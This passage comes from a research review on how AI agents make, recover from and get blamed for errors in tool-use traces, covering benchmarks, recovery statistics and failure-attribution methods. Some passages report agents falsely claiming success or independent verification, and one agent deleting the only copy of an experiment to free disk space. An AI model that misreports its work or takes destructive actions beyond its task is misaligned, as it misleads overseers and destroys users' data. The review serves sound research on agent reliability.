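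In another test, 13 models had to save a change to a code repository with a message that contained quotation marks. They all wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only one of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success.

The repair, a program called INTACT, delivers the command by a route that the faulty hop does not interpret, such as saving it in a file for the shell to read. If no safe route exists, INTACT does not run the command. The researchers repeated the recorded actions of failed benchmark runs with only the delivery repaired. Of the 173 runs in which a hop had changed a call, 137 now succeeded, compared with none of the 187 in which no call had changed. This is good evidence that the changed calls caused those 137 failures. On the chains of dependent calls, using the PowerShell launch that splits values, the repair raised three models' combined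 correct answers from 9 to 74 out of 405. Showing the models the command as sent and as received did not significantly help them.

An ordinary trace contains the model's call and the result it received, but not the text that reached each hop, so readers tend to blame the model for failures. When a language model judged 102 failures from their traces, it blamed the agent's model for 97, although human annotators attributed 56 of them to the delivery.

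### Which changes are loud and which are silent

The loud changes in these experiments mostly resemble the syntactic errors described earlier, and the silent ones the semantic errors.

| Change | Usual result | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Argument name that does not exist | Loud | A tool that ignores unknown arguments would accept it |
| Wrong type or format | Usually loud | Some tools convert the value or do not check it |
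| Missing required argument | Loud | The tool cannot run |
| Missing or unrequested optional argument | Silent | The tool returns a broader or narrower result |
| Valid but wrong customer, region or date | Silent | The record exists and the tool cannot know which one the user meant |
| False tool description | Silent | The tool still runs |
| Missing or false data in a tool's output | Usually silent | The agent may notice a contradiction |
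| Merged backslashes | Usually silent | The altered text is often still valid code |
| Command cut short | Loud in the recorded sessions | The error message refers to the agent's text |

Most differences between two traces can be harmless even if one wrong value ruins a run. Yagubyan concluded that variation in arguments is benign, but much of that variation was harmless wording. The silent changes in this table were to values and instructions that determine what a tool does.

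A reviewer of the refund run therefore needs to check the customer number, order number, item number, amount and email address against the request and the shop's records. The stated reason for the refund and the wording of the email matter much less.

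## Annotated traces: where errors begin and how often agents recover

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the error and where to put it. Other researchers collect ordinary runs and mark the errors that agents made on their own. These annotations show where errors begin, how often agents recover and what happens when they don't, but the results depend heavily on what the annotators count as an error or a recovery.

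### How annotators mark an error

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 traces of agents working on a desktop computer or the web, and found 1,403 errors in them. For each error they recorded up to three points:

- The onset is the first step at which the error appears.
- Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something specific to correct it.
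- Recovery is the first step at which the trace shows that the error, or the obstacle it caused, is gone.

In one run, an agent was searching for a flight. At step 3 it clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the airline's website to resume the search.

An agent can also recover without showing that it recognised the error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that already knows which of two products fits the budget but keeps switching between their pages. It recovers when it selects the right one, even if it never mentions the wasted steps. Of the 725 recoveries in the data, 172 had no recognition point.

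Two language models labelled the traces independently, and three researchers checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and agreed on new labels. They could see the models' labels and explanations as they checked, which may have made them more likely to accept a wrong label. The researchers could also easily have overlooked an error that both models missed.

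### Recovery in desktop and web tasks

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 errors in web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Agents usually recognised an error within about one step, but the time they needed to correct it varied more. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

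The medians cover only errors from which agents recovered. Nearly half of the desktop errors were still there when the run ended, so a median of two steps implies only that at least a quarter of all desktop errors disappeared that quickly.

The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret. The desktop agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, and their traces included screenshots. The web agent, SeeAct, used GPT-5, and its traces had no screenshots, so annotators had less evidence that an error had been corrected and may have missed some recoveries.

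The three desktop models are easier to compare because they attempted the same tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. The models didn't necessarily make the same errors, so some may have made errors that were easier to fix. All three are older than today's leading models.

After an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse a correction that worked, but the same pattern could appear without any learning because some types of error are easier to fix than others. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong field can usually click again, so it is likely to recover each time it makes that error.

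### Why partial recovery helped so little

Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result in 727 traces that contained errors.

| Errors from which the agent recovered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none, probably because a single remaining error can make a task fail. If the refund agent corrects a mistyped order number but still sends the email to the Leeds address, the customer in Bristol doesn't receive it.

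The groups also differ in ways unrelated to recovery. A partly recovered run must contain at least two errors, whereas a run in either of the other groups may contain just one. Runs with several errors probably come from harder tasks, which agents complete less often anyway. Task difficulty may also account for part of the 60.0%, since an easy task makes errors easier to fix and success more likely. The table therefore doesn't show that fixing the last error in a partly recovered run would raise its chance of success from 18% to 60%.

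About a fifth of the runs without any recovery still succeeded. Some of their errors may not have affected the result, such as a wrong refund reason that no later step uses.

### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 traces from three benchmarks: 1,851 from TerminalBench, where agents type commands in a terminal; 565 from SWE-bench, where agents repair software; and 102 from BixBench, where agents analyse biological data.

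Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step had to meet three conditions to count:

- The agent committed to a decision or action, and did not merely read something.
- The decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the mistake. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A third annotator settled the disagreements.

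Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether the agents had noticed. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples were smaller.

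In the failed runs selected for the TRAVERSE benchmark, the first mistake came earlier in terminal tasks (median step 7) than in software repair (median step 14). The median run lasted 24 steps in terminal tasks and 23 in software repair.

Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Action errors, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A failed command therefore often results from an earlier error, such as a false belief about which programs are installed. These shares are approximate because language models sorted the mistakes into types, and two of the models agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.66 for the broad types).

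Wrong steps also tended to follow other wrong steps. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Differences in task difficulty could explain some of this increase. Repetition can also add to it, because an agent that runs the same failing command ten times can produce ten wrong steps in this study, whereas Duan and colleagues would count one error.

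### Why the recovery rates differ

Most of the gap between the 54.8% and the 30.5% comes from what the two studies measure. Duan and colleagues count a recovery when a particular error is gone, while Rahman and colleagues count one only if the agent then solves the whole task. An agent that corrects a wrong click and later fails for another reason counts as recovered in the first study but not in the second.

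The results are much closer when we compare how often agents still completed the task in runs with at least one marked error. Rahman and colleagues found that they did so in 30.5% of these runs. Duan and colleagues don't report this figure, but their completion rates and average recovery rates imply that it was about 30% to 40%.

The studies also define errors differently. Duan and colleagues count a click on the wrong field as an error, while Rahman and colleagues count only decisions that lead away from any solution. Taken literally, the second definition would make recovery impossible, but agents solved the task in 343 of the runs with a marked mistake, so the annotators must have applied it less strictly. The errors it covers are still harder to undo than a wrong click.

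Recovery also varied by type of task, with agents solving 72% of software tasks after a first mistake but only 19% of terminal tasks. The overall figure is low largely because most of the runs came from the terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test reveals an error and a passing test confirms the repair. That is plausible, but the terminal tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Rahman and colleagues call the terminal tasks "computer use", although their agents typed commands, whereas those in the study by Duan and colleagues clicked through a desktop.

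There is less evidence that the gap comes from some errors being harder to notice, because agents that noticed their mistakes recovered about as often as those that didn't. In software tasks, agents recovered 76% of the time in both cases. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. An agent can repair a program by working until the tests pass, without acknowledging its original mistake. In a terminal, it may know that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

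This comparison could hide a benefit of noticing errors, because agents may be more likely to notice serious errors, which are also harder to fix. Duan and colleagues report recognition times only for errors that agents recovered from, so those times can't show whether noticing helps.

### Whether locating errors improves results

Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best picked the annotated step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The researchers then used 1,904 traces with labelled steps to train Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of a run.

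To test whether this skill improves results, the researchers gave Scout several finished attempts at each task and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | Success with one attempt | Success when Scout chose |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose among the same attempts. But that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain over a single attempt is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the table's single-attempt figure is for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% with one attempt, so the gain over that score is only 1.2 percentage points.

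The test shows that a model trained to find errors can help choose between finished runs. It doesn't show that an agent would recover if told where its mistake was, because Scout never interrupted a run. The grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and its models did better after a note that named the mistake and gave the right value.

Interrupting every run that contains an error would be wasteful if the agent is about to correct it anyway, so Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a program that predicts whether an agent will recover, using at most the last five steps up to the error. It identified 75% of the uncorrected errors in runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% in those by Kimi K2.5. They did not test whether interrupting at those points would have saved the runs.

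### Errors in successful runs

A run can contain errors even when its final result is correct. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by deep-research agents, which answer difficult questions through long sequences of searches. Three models each attempted 465 tasks, once in each of two harnesses. They divided every trace into segments with a single aim, such as finding a source or checking a claim. Language models flagged possible errors, and two experts checked each trace.

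The annotators labeled a segment as an error if it introduced, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the answer. They did not count mistakes from which the agent recovered. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones, so many successful runs must have reached the right answer despite a faulty claim that the agent never corrected.

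One task was to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad within two years. A subagent reported that it had found a historian with seven matching talks, but the trace contained no searches by that subagent. The main agent accepted the report and claimed in its final answer to have verified everything independently. The title was correct, so a grader who checked only the title would have missed the false claim.

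Gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with several rarer types, including skipping a check, searching among the wrong candidates, misreading a condition and sticking to an early guess. This makes sense, because a claim without evidence may still be true, while a misread condition usually leads to the wrong answer. This is a correlation, however, and harder questions may produce more of the types linked to failure.

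One agent chose the wrong snooker final early in its run and spent its later searches trying to make that final fit the question. The question specified when the losing player had turned professional, but the agent used the winner's date. Each new search made the guess look better supported without testing it against other matches.

Errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Wang and colleagues found them in 2.9% of segments where the agent searched, 60.5% of those where it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer. Part of this difference comes from how errors were defined, since annotators did not count a failed search or a tentative guess as an error.

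Together, the figures for successful and failed runs imply that about 27% of runs with a marked error still ended in a correct answer. This is close to the 30.5% in the study by Rahman and colleagues, though this may be partly a coincidence because the tasks and definitions differ. Among the tasks that agents solved, Rahman and colleagues also found marked mistakes in 44% of software tasks and 23% of terminal tasks.

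Some successful runs did lasting damage. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues had two language models look for such actions. One flagged irreversible destruction in 3 solved runs, and the other in 14. Step labels don't reliably reveal this kind of harm either. One of the models flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and 54% of them were in steps labelled correct.

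### Errors that persist across rounds

Some agents make several tool calls at once, so an error can affect several branches of the work before the agent sees any results. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests how well models diagnose such errors and revise their plans. Its 10,626 test cases were built from errors in recorded runs and errors inserted deliberately. In the easier cases, the error came from the latest round of calls, while in the harder ones, errors had persisted or accumulated over several rounds.

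A language model scored most aspects of the diagnosis and the new plan. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2 in the easier cases and 66.9 in the harder ones, while GPT-4o scored 51.5 and 44.7. Even so, every model completed the task with its revised plan in about 89% of cases or more. The agents often made unnecessary or repeated calls on the way to the goal, which lowered their scores.

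Guan and colleagues examined two models in more detail and found that redundant calls were the hardest error for both to diagnose. These calls usually raise no error message because they return valid results. Agents also repeat actions that have visibly failed. Rerunning a failed command unchanged was one of the most common action errors in the traces Rahman and colleagues studied. The tools in ParaRecover were simulated, so an extra call did little harm, unlike a duplicate refund in a live system.

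## Finding the step that caused a failure

An annotator can mark ten errors in a failed run without knowing which one made it fail. Developers want to find that error, because fixing the others may change nothing. Researchers call this search failure attribution. To find the error, they either read the trace or change a step and rerun the rest.

### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, spell this out as a procedure. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at t with a correct one that the agent could have taken, and let the agent continue. If the new run succeeds, t is a decisive error. The decisive step, t*, is the first of these:

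t* = min{t : t is a decisive error}.

Here is another invented version of the refund run. It succeeds if the Bristol customer gets her refund and no one else receives money.

| Step | Tool | Main argument | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_customers | "Dana Reys" | No matches |
| 2 | search_customers | "Dana Reyes" | C-1041, Leeds; C-2877, Bristol |
| 3 | list_orders | C-1041 | O-5588 |
| 4 | list_items | O-5588 | I-1, ceramic lamp, £44.00 |
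| 5 | issue_refund | O-5588, I-1, £44.00 | Accepted |
| 6 | send_email | dana.r@example.com | Error: mailbox full |

The first error is the misspelled name in step 1, but the agent corrects it at once. The failure becomes visible in step 6, when the email doesn't arrive, but by then the money has gone to Leeds. The decisive step is step 3, where the agent picks the wrong customer and gets back an order that looks ordinary. The agent could also have prevented the failure in step 5 by looking up the Bristol customer's orders before paying. Because a run can have more than one such step, the decisive step is defined as the earliest.

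The definition also requires a "correction", so the original step must have been wrong. In step 2 the agent could have searched for "Dana Reyes, Bristol", found a single match and avoided the mistake. But its actual search was not wrong, so step 2 doesn't count as the decisive step. Without this requirement, the decisive step would be earlier in many runs, because a well-chosen early action can prevent many kinds of later mistakes.

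### Asking a model to read the trace

The method that takes the least compute is to give the trace to a language model and ask it which step caused the failure. The model can read the whole trace and answer once (all-at-once), or check each step in order as it comes (step-by-step). It can also pick the half of the run that contains the error and keep halving it until one step is left.

The prompt has to define carefully which step the model should look for. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the model to choose the step that introduced an error over later steps that only repeat or amplify it. Without this instruction, a model might well blame one of those later steps.

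This method is usually measured first on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Its algorithm-generated part has 126 runs and its hand-crafted part has 58, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Each run is labelled with the decisive step and the agent responsible. Step-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names exactly the labelled step. The best early result was 14.2%, according to *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026).

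*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark whose labels don't depend on an annotator's judgement. Liu, Xi and colleagues took successful runs from 26 benchmarks, replayed each one exactly up to some step, inserted one error as the label and let the run fail, which produced 12,326 failed runs. *CatchBench* (2026) records 10,784 rows in the public dataset on 15 August 2026, so its size has apparently varied, and a score needs to come with the version it was measured on.

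Jin and colleagues tested several methods on both benchmarks, using 1,251 text-only runs from Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all-at-once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step-by-step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

ReCast feeds the trace to an unmodified language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activations at each step. A small network trained on labelled runs then uses these activations to rank the steps. ReCast reaches 91.4% accuracy on Who&When Pro, which appears to be the best published result.

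Random guessing averages about 13% over both parts of Who&When, so the early 14.2% was hardly better than chance, although the two tests may have counted candidate steps differently. On Who&When Pro, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Two other models that read those runs all at once, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did no better than guessing, with scores of 21.1% and 26.0%.

ReCast probably won't reach 91.4% accuracy on ordinary failures. It got that score on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same benchmark, whose errors came from the same insertion procedure. When it trained on a separate collection and was tested on the original Who&When, its accuracy was half as high or lower. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark itself, because GPT-5.6 Luna's step-by-step score was also two or three times as high on Who&When Pro without any such training.

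An inserted error may also look different from the surrounding text, so a trained model could learn to spot insertions without learning what causes failures. *CatchBench* guards against this in its own data by rejecting an insertion method if a simple detector can succeed just by looking for signs of insertion.

A method can also score well by using only a step's position in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a set of failed customer-service runs in which always naming the last step was right 88% of the time for airline tasks and 96% for retail tasks. Some of those runs had only one step. An attribution score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a rule that always names the first or last step.

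### Attribution without step labels

Experts need time to label the step that caused a failure, but an automatic test can often detect that a run failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues built SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without labels showing where they went wrong.

SOAP also uses a language model's internal activations. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in the activations come from ordinary steps. SOAP finds these patterns with singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into its main directions of variation. It gives a step a high error score if the step's activations fit a chosen band of these directions poorly.

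On their own, these scores tend to flag a step that comes after the mistake. Once the agent has made a mistake, it works from a history that includes it, and its failed retries may look more unusual than the mistake itself. The researchers call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the later steps trying to get back from an irrelevant page.

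To correct for this, SOAP passes part of each later score back to the earlier steps it depends on. It estimates the dependencies from attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier text as it processes later text. If S is a step's own score and B the weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it, then

new score = S + γB,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the wrong customer in step 3 scores 4 and the failed email in step 6 scores 5. If the steps that depend on step 3 average 4.5 and γ is 0.5, step 3 rises to 6.25. Step 6 has no later steps, so it stays at 5 and step 3 comes out on top.

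With the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. These figures are close to ReCast's, but the tests differ. SOAP was tested on only half the runs, including 29 hand-crafted ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose γ and other settings using labels from another fifth of the runs, so SOAP still needs some labels in practice.

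Attention weights are also weaker evidence of cause when they come from a different model than the one that ran the agent. They then show what that model connected when reading the trace, which may not be what the agent used.

### Replacing a step and running the rest again

An experiment can test whether correcting a step would have saved the run, which naming the right step doesn't show on its own. Suppose a developer restores the invented refund run to just before steps 1, 3 and 6 in turn. From each point, the developer has the agent continue 20 times after its original action and 20 times after a replacement.

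| Step | Original → replacement | Successes with original | Successes with replacement | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Dana Reys" → "Dana Reyes" | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 5 points (−23 to 32) |
| 3 | C-1041 → C-2877 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 points (52 to 90) |
| 6 | Email Leeds → email Bristol | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points (−16 to 16) |

Replacing the customer number clearly raises the agent's success rate. Even the low end of the confidence interval, calculated here with Newcombe's method for two proportions, is a gain of 52 percentage points. In two runs with the wrong number, the agent noticed the city, went back and succeeded. Two runs with the right number failed for some other reason.

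The result for step 1 is much less certain. With twenty continuations on each side, the developer can't distinguish a harmless misspelling from one that changes the success rate by 20 points. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take nearly 700 continuations on each side. The counts for step 6 also leave some doubt, but the developer knows that the money has already gone, so a different email can't make the run succeed.

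The developer needs the continuations with the original action for comparison. The agent succeeds almost as often with the misspelling as with the correct spelling, because it chooses between the two customers again in step 3 and usually chooses correctly. Without these continuations, the developer could only compare the replacements with the failed run, and correcting the spelling would seem to prevent the failure 70% of the time.

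### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this confound using a program that doesn't need a replacement action. For each step, the program keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times, compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run, and calculates a confidence interval. Other settings let a developer force a particular action, change a tool's output, edit the history or swap the model.

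Resampling a step also resamples everything after it. In the refund run, a new choice at step 1, 2 or 3 gives the agent another chance to pick the Bristol customer, so all three steps seem to have an effect. To address this, Shah picks the latest step whose interval still excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. The agent rarely goes back after step 3, so step 3 would most likely be the point of commitment in this run.

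The rule can name a later step than the usual definition of the decisive step, which takes the earliest. If the agent often checked the city just before paying, resampling step 5 would also rescue many runs. The rule would then name step 5, although the decisive step under the usual definition would still be the wrong choice of customer. The two pick the same step only if the agent seldom corrects its mistake before the damage is done.

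Shah tested the program on two synthetic models in which he had planted the cause, and it found the cause in both. This confirms that the calculations work on cases with a known answer, but it doesn't show how well they work on real agents.

### Steps that matter jointly

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes to the wrong person only if the agent picks the wrong customer and then skips a postcode check. Naming only one of these steps as the cause would leave out the other's part in the failure.

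Shah divides responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. In his test model with two such steps, the published total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The chance of failure then depends on how many of the two mistakes the program keeps from the recorded run:

| Mistakes kept | Chance of failure |
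|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping one mistake first, without the other, raises the chance of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Keeping it second, with the other already kept, raises the chance by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. Each mistake's Shapley value is the average over both orders, (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The two values add up to 0.91, the difference in the chance of failure between keeping neither mistake and keeping both. Shah's program estimated the values at 0.44 and 0.45, and at almost zero for a third, irrelevant step.

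Resampling one step at a time gives a different answer. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the probability of failure drops by 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers it by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total to be divided between the steps. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

The computation needed for Shapley values grows quickly with the number of steps, because n steps have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Shah's program estimates the values from random orderings of the steps and stops when it reaches a set limit.

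### Minimal repairs

CausalFlow, a program built by Bonagiri and colleagues, looks for the smallest edit that would turn a failed run into a success. For each step, a language model receives the earlier steps and a message about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow tries them in turn and works out what the later steps would then produce. If any correction leads to success, it marks the step as responsible and keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

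| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | Difficult questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| Total | | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

Many of these repairs are not certain. On the two web benchmarks, CausalFlow used a language model to predict whether the edited run would succeed. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one in ten predicted successes was wrong, which lowers the rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The paper describes the GSM8K outcomes as predicted in one place and executed in another. The MBPP counts are also inconsistent, since 523 successes and 488 failures make 1,011 runs, but the listed total is 947.

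The model that proposed corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the result on SealQA Hard dropped by 21 percentage points, which would leave almost no repairs there. It dropped by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. On the hard web questions, the model probably based most of its edits more on the answer than on a diagnosis of the faulty step.

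CausalFlow also doesn't rerun the later steps with the original step unchanged, as a control. If the later steps vary from run to run, some repairs will succeed by luck. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time on any rerun. Three attempts to repair an irrelevant step would then produce at least one success 49% of the time, and in those cases CausalFlow would mark the step as responsible for the failure.

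A developer who only wants more tasks solved may not need to find the step that caused a failure. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80.3% of failed MBPP runs, almost twice CausalFlow's share, though with larger edits. It repaired a smaller share than CausalFlow on the other three benchmarks. Its repair rates on GSM8K (2.9%) and MedBrowseComp (3.8%) were far below CausalFlow's, while its rate on SealQA Hard (16.7%) was only about five points lower.

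### The case for an executed comparison

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished trace can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They therefore object to a common way of explaining agents' behaviour, in which researchers collect finished traces, have a person or a model label what went wrong, and report the most frequent labels as causes.

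In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio comparing service responses with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the two.

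Their alternative is to freeze a run partway through, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change, which in the refund run could look like this:

| Change to the history | Example after step 3 |
|---|---|
| Repair the error | The history shows that the agent looked up C-2877 |
| Attribute the same text to another source | The choice of C-1041 seems to come from a tool or another agent |
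| Substitute neutral text of equal length | Harmless calls replace those about the Leeds customer |
| Insert an error | The history of a correct run now contains C-1041 |

Researchers have used each kind of change separately. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own thought.

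The shop's database stays the same in all four cases, which isolates the effect of the history. But this can create an unnatural situation if the error has already changed the environment, as in the meal-plan experiment described earlier. To measure the whole effect of the error, the experimenter has to restart the run before the error happens or change the history and the database together.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard with two parts:

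1. A claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should come with an executed test of that run. The test removes, replaces or re-attributes the suspected cause, and repeats the continuation unless replay is exact. Alternatively, the researcher can use an estimation method that has passed validation on a representative set of such tests, and report its uncertainty.
2. The researcher should report how closely a restored run matches the live one when no one has edited the history. Depending on the claim, the two should agree step by step or produce similar enough outcomes over many runs. The margin has to be set in advance, and a further check should confirm that the comparison could detect a mismatch.

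Shah's program, CausalFlow and Who&When Pro all execute at least some changes, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none reports measuring how well restored runs match live runs. In a test on 24 saved states, five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator that determined when tools failed. The test used no language model, and the final scores never differed, so it is unclear how often such a mismatch would change a conclusion about a real agent.

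The standard is still a proposal, and neither of these measurements applies it. Under its second route, a method that reads traces could qualify after enough testing against executed changes. Who&When Pro partly meets the need for a test set of this kind, but its inserted errors may not be representative of the mistakes agents make on their own.

### When reading is the better choice

Rerunning the rest of a run can take many tool calls. For a 100-step run, 20 continuations from every step would need about 100,000, and a control with the original actions would double that. The tools may also be live. If the developer continued the refund run 20 times from step 5 with the shop's real payment system, the woman in Leeds could receive another £880. For this reason, Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones, which are safe but may respond differently. An old run may be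 impossible to continue if the model has been retired or the database has changed.

Some mistakes are also clear from the trace, such as the choice of the Leeds customer in step 3. The trace doesn't prove that the run would have succeeded with the right number, but there is little reason to doubt it, because the trace shows that the money went to Leeds as a result of the wrong one.

Developers can also do the replays in advance. *AgenTracer* (2026) uses replays and inserted errors to label failed runs, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters to find the decisive step from the trace. The trained model can analyze a live failure without repeating any of the run's actions. It outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When, but Jin and colleagues report that its accuracy was only 37.3% on the algorithm-generated runs and 20.7% on the hand-crafted ones.

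A reader with that accuracy is more useful for making a shortlist of steps than for picking out the one that caused the failure. On 85 failed runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78.0% of the time. A developer could check those five steps against the request and the records, then rerun the doubtful ones with simulated tools.

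## Replaying recorded runs

To test a suspicious step in a failed run, a developer has to decide which parts to run again and which to take from the record. In a live rerun, the agent starts from the beginning with real model calls and tools. In a full replay, all model and tool outputs come from the record. In a partial replay, chosen parts run again and the rest come from the record.

| Operation | Question it answers | Use on the run with the wrong Dana Reyes |
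|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | How does the agent handle this request now? | Repeat the request 100 times and count how often the agent picks the Leeds customer |
| Full replay | Does the code around the model still do the same thing with the same outputs? | Check that a new version of the harness still passes C-1041 to each tool unchanged |
| Partial replay | What happens if one part changes and the rest stays the same? | Send the recorded refund request to a refund tool that now checks the customer's city |

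A full replay of this run takes the choice of customer from the record, so it picks the Leeds customer even if the developer has since rewritten the agent's instructions. The replay therefore can't show whether the new instructions work.

A live rerun can show how a changed step affects the rest of a run, but the original failure may not come back. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems on web tasks and ran each task three more times from the start. Even at temperature 0, only 68% of the reruns ended in the same failure, and 41% of the failures came back all three times. If a developer changes something and the next live rerun succeeds, the change may not be the reason.

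SymTrace, a program by the same researchers, restarts the system and answers its model and tool calls from the record up to a chosen point, after which the calls are live. 81% of replays ended in the original failure, and 52% of failures recurred in all three replays. The live calls could still vary, so complete agreement with the original runs was unlikely.

A partial replay can also take every model output from the record and run only the tools. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Good to Go* for routine jobs such as logging the weather every half hour. The model does the job once, and a program then repeats its tool calls with the current time and fresh results filled in. The sequence of tools was identical in 100 repetitions, as expected, because the program follows a fixed list. The program doesn't check whether the outputs still make sense, so the log could fill with nonsense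 if the weather service changed the layout of its replies.

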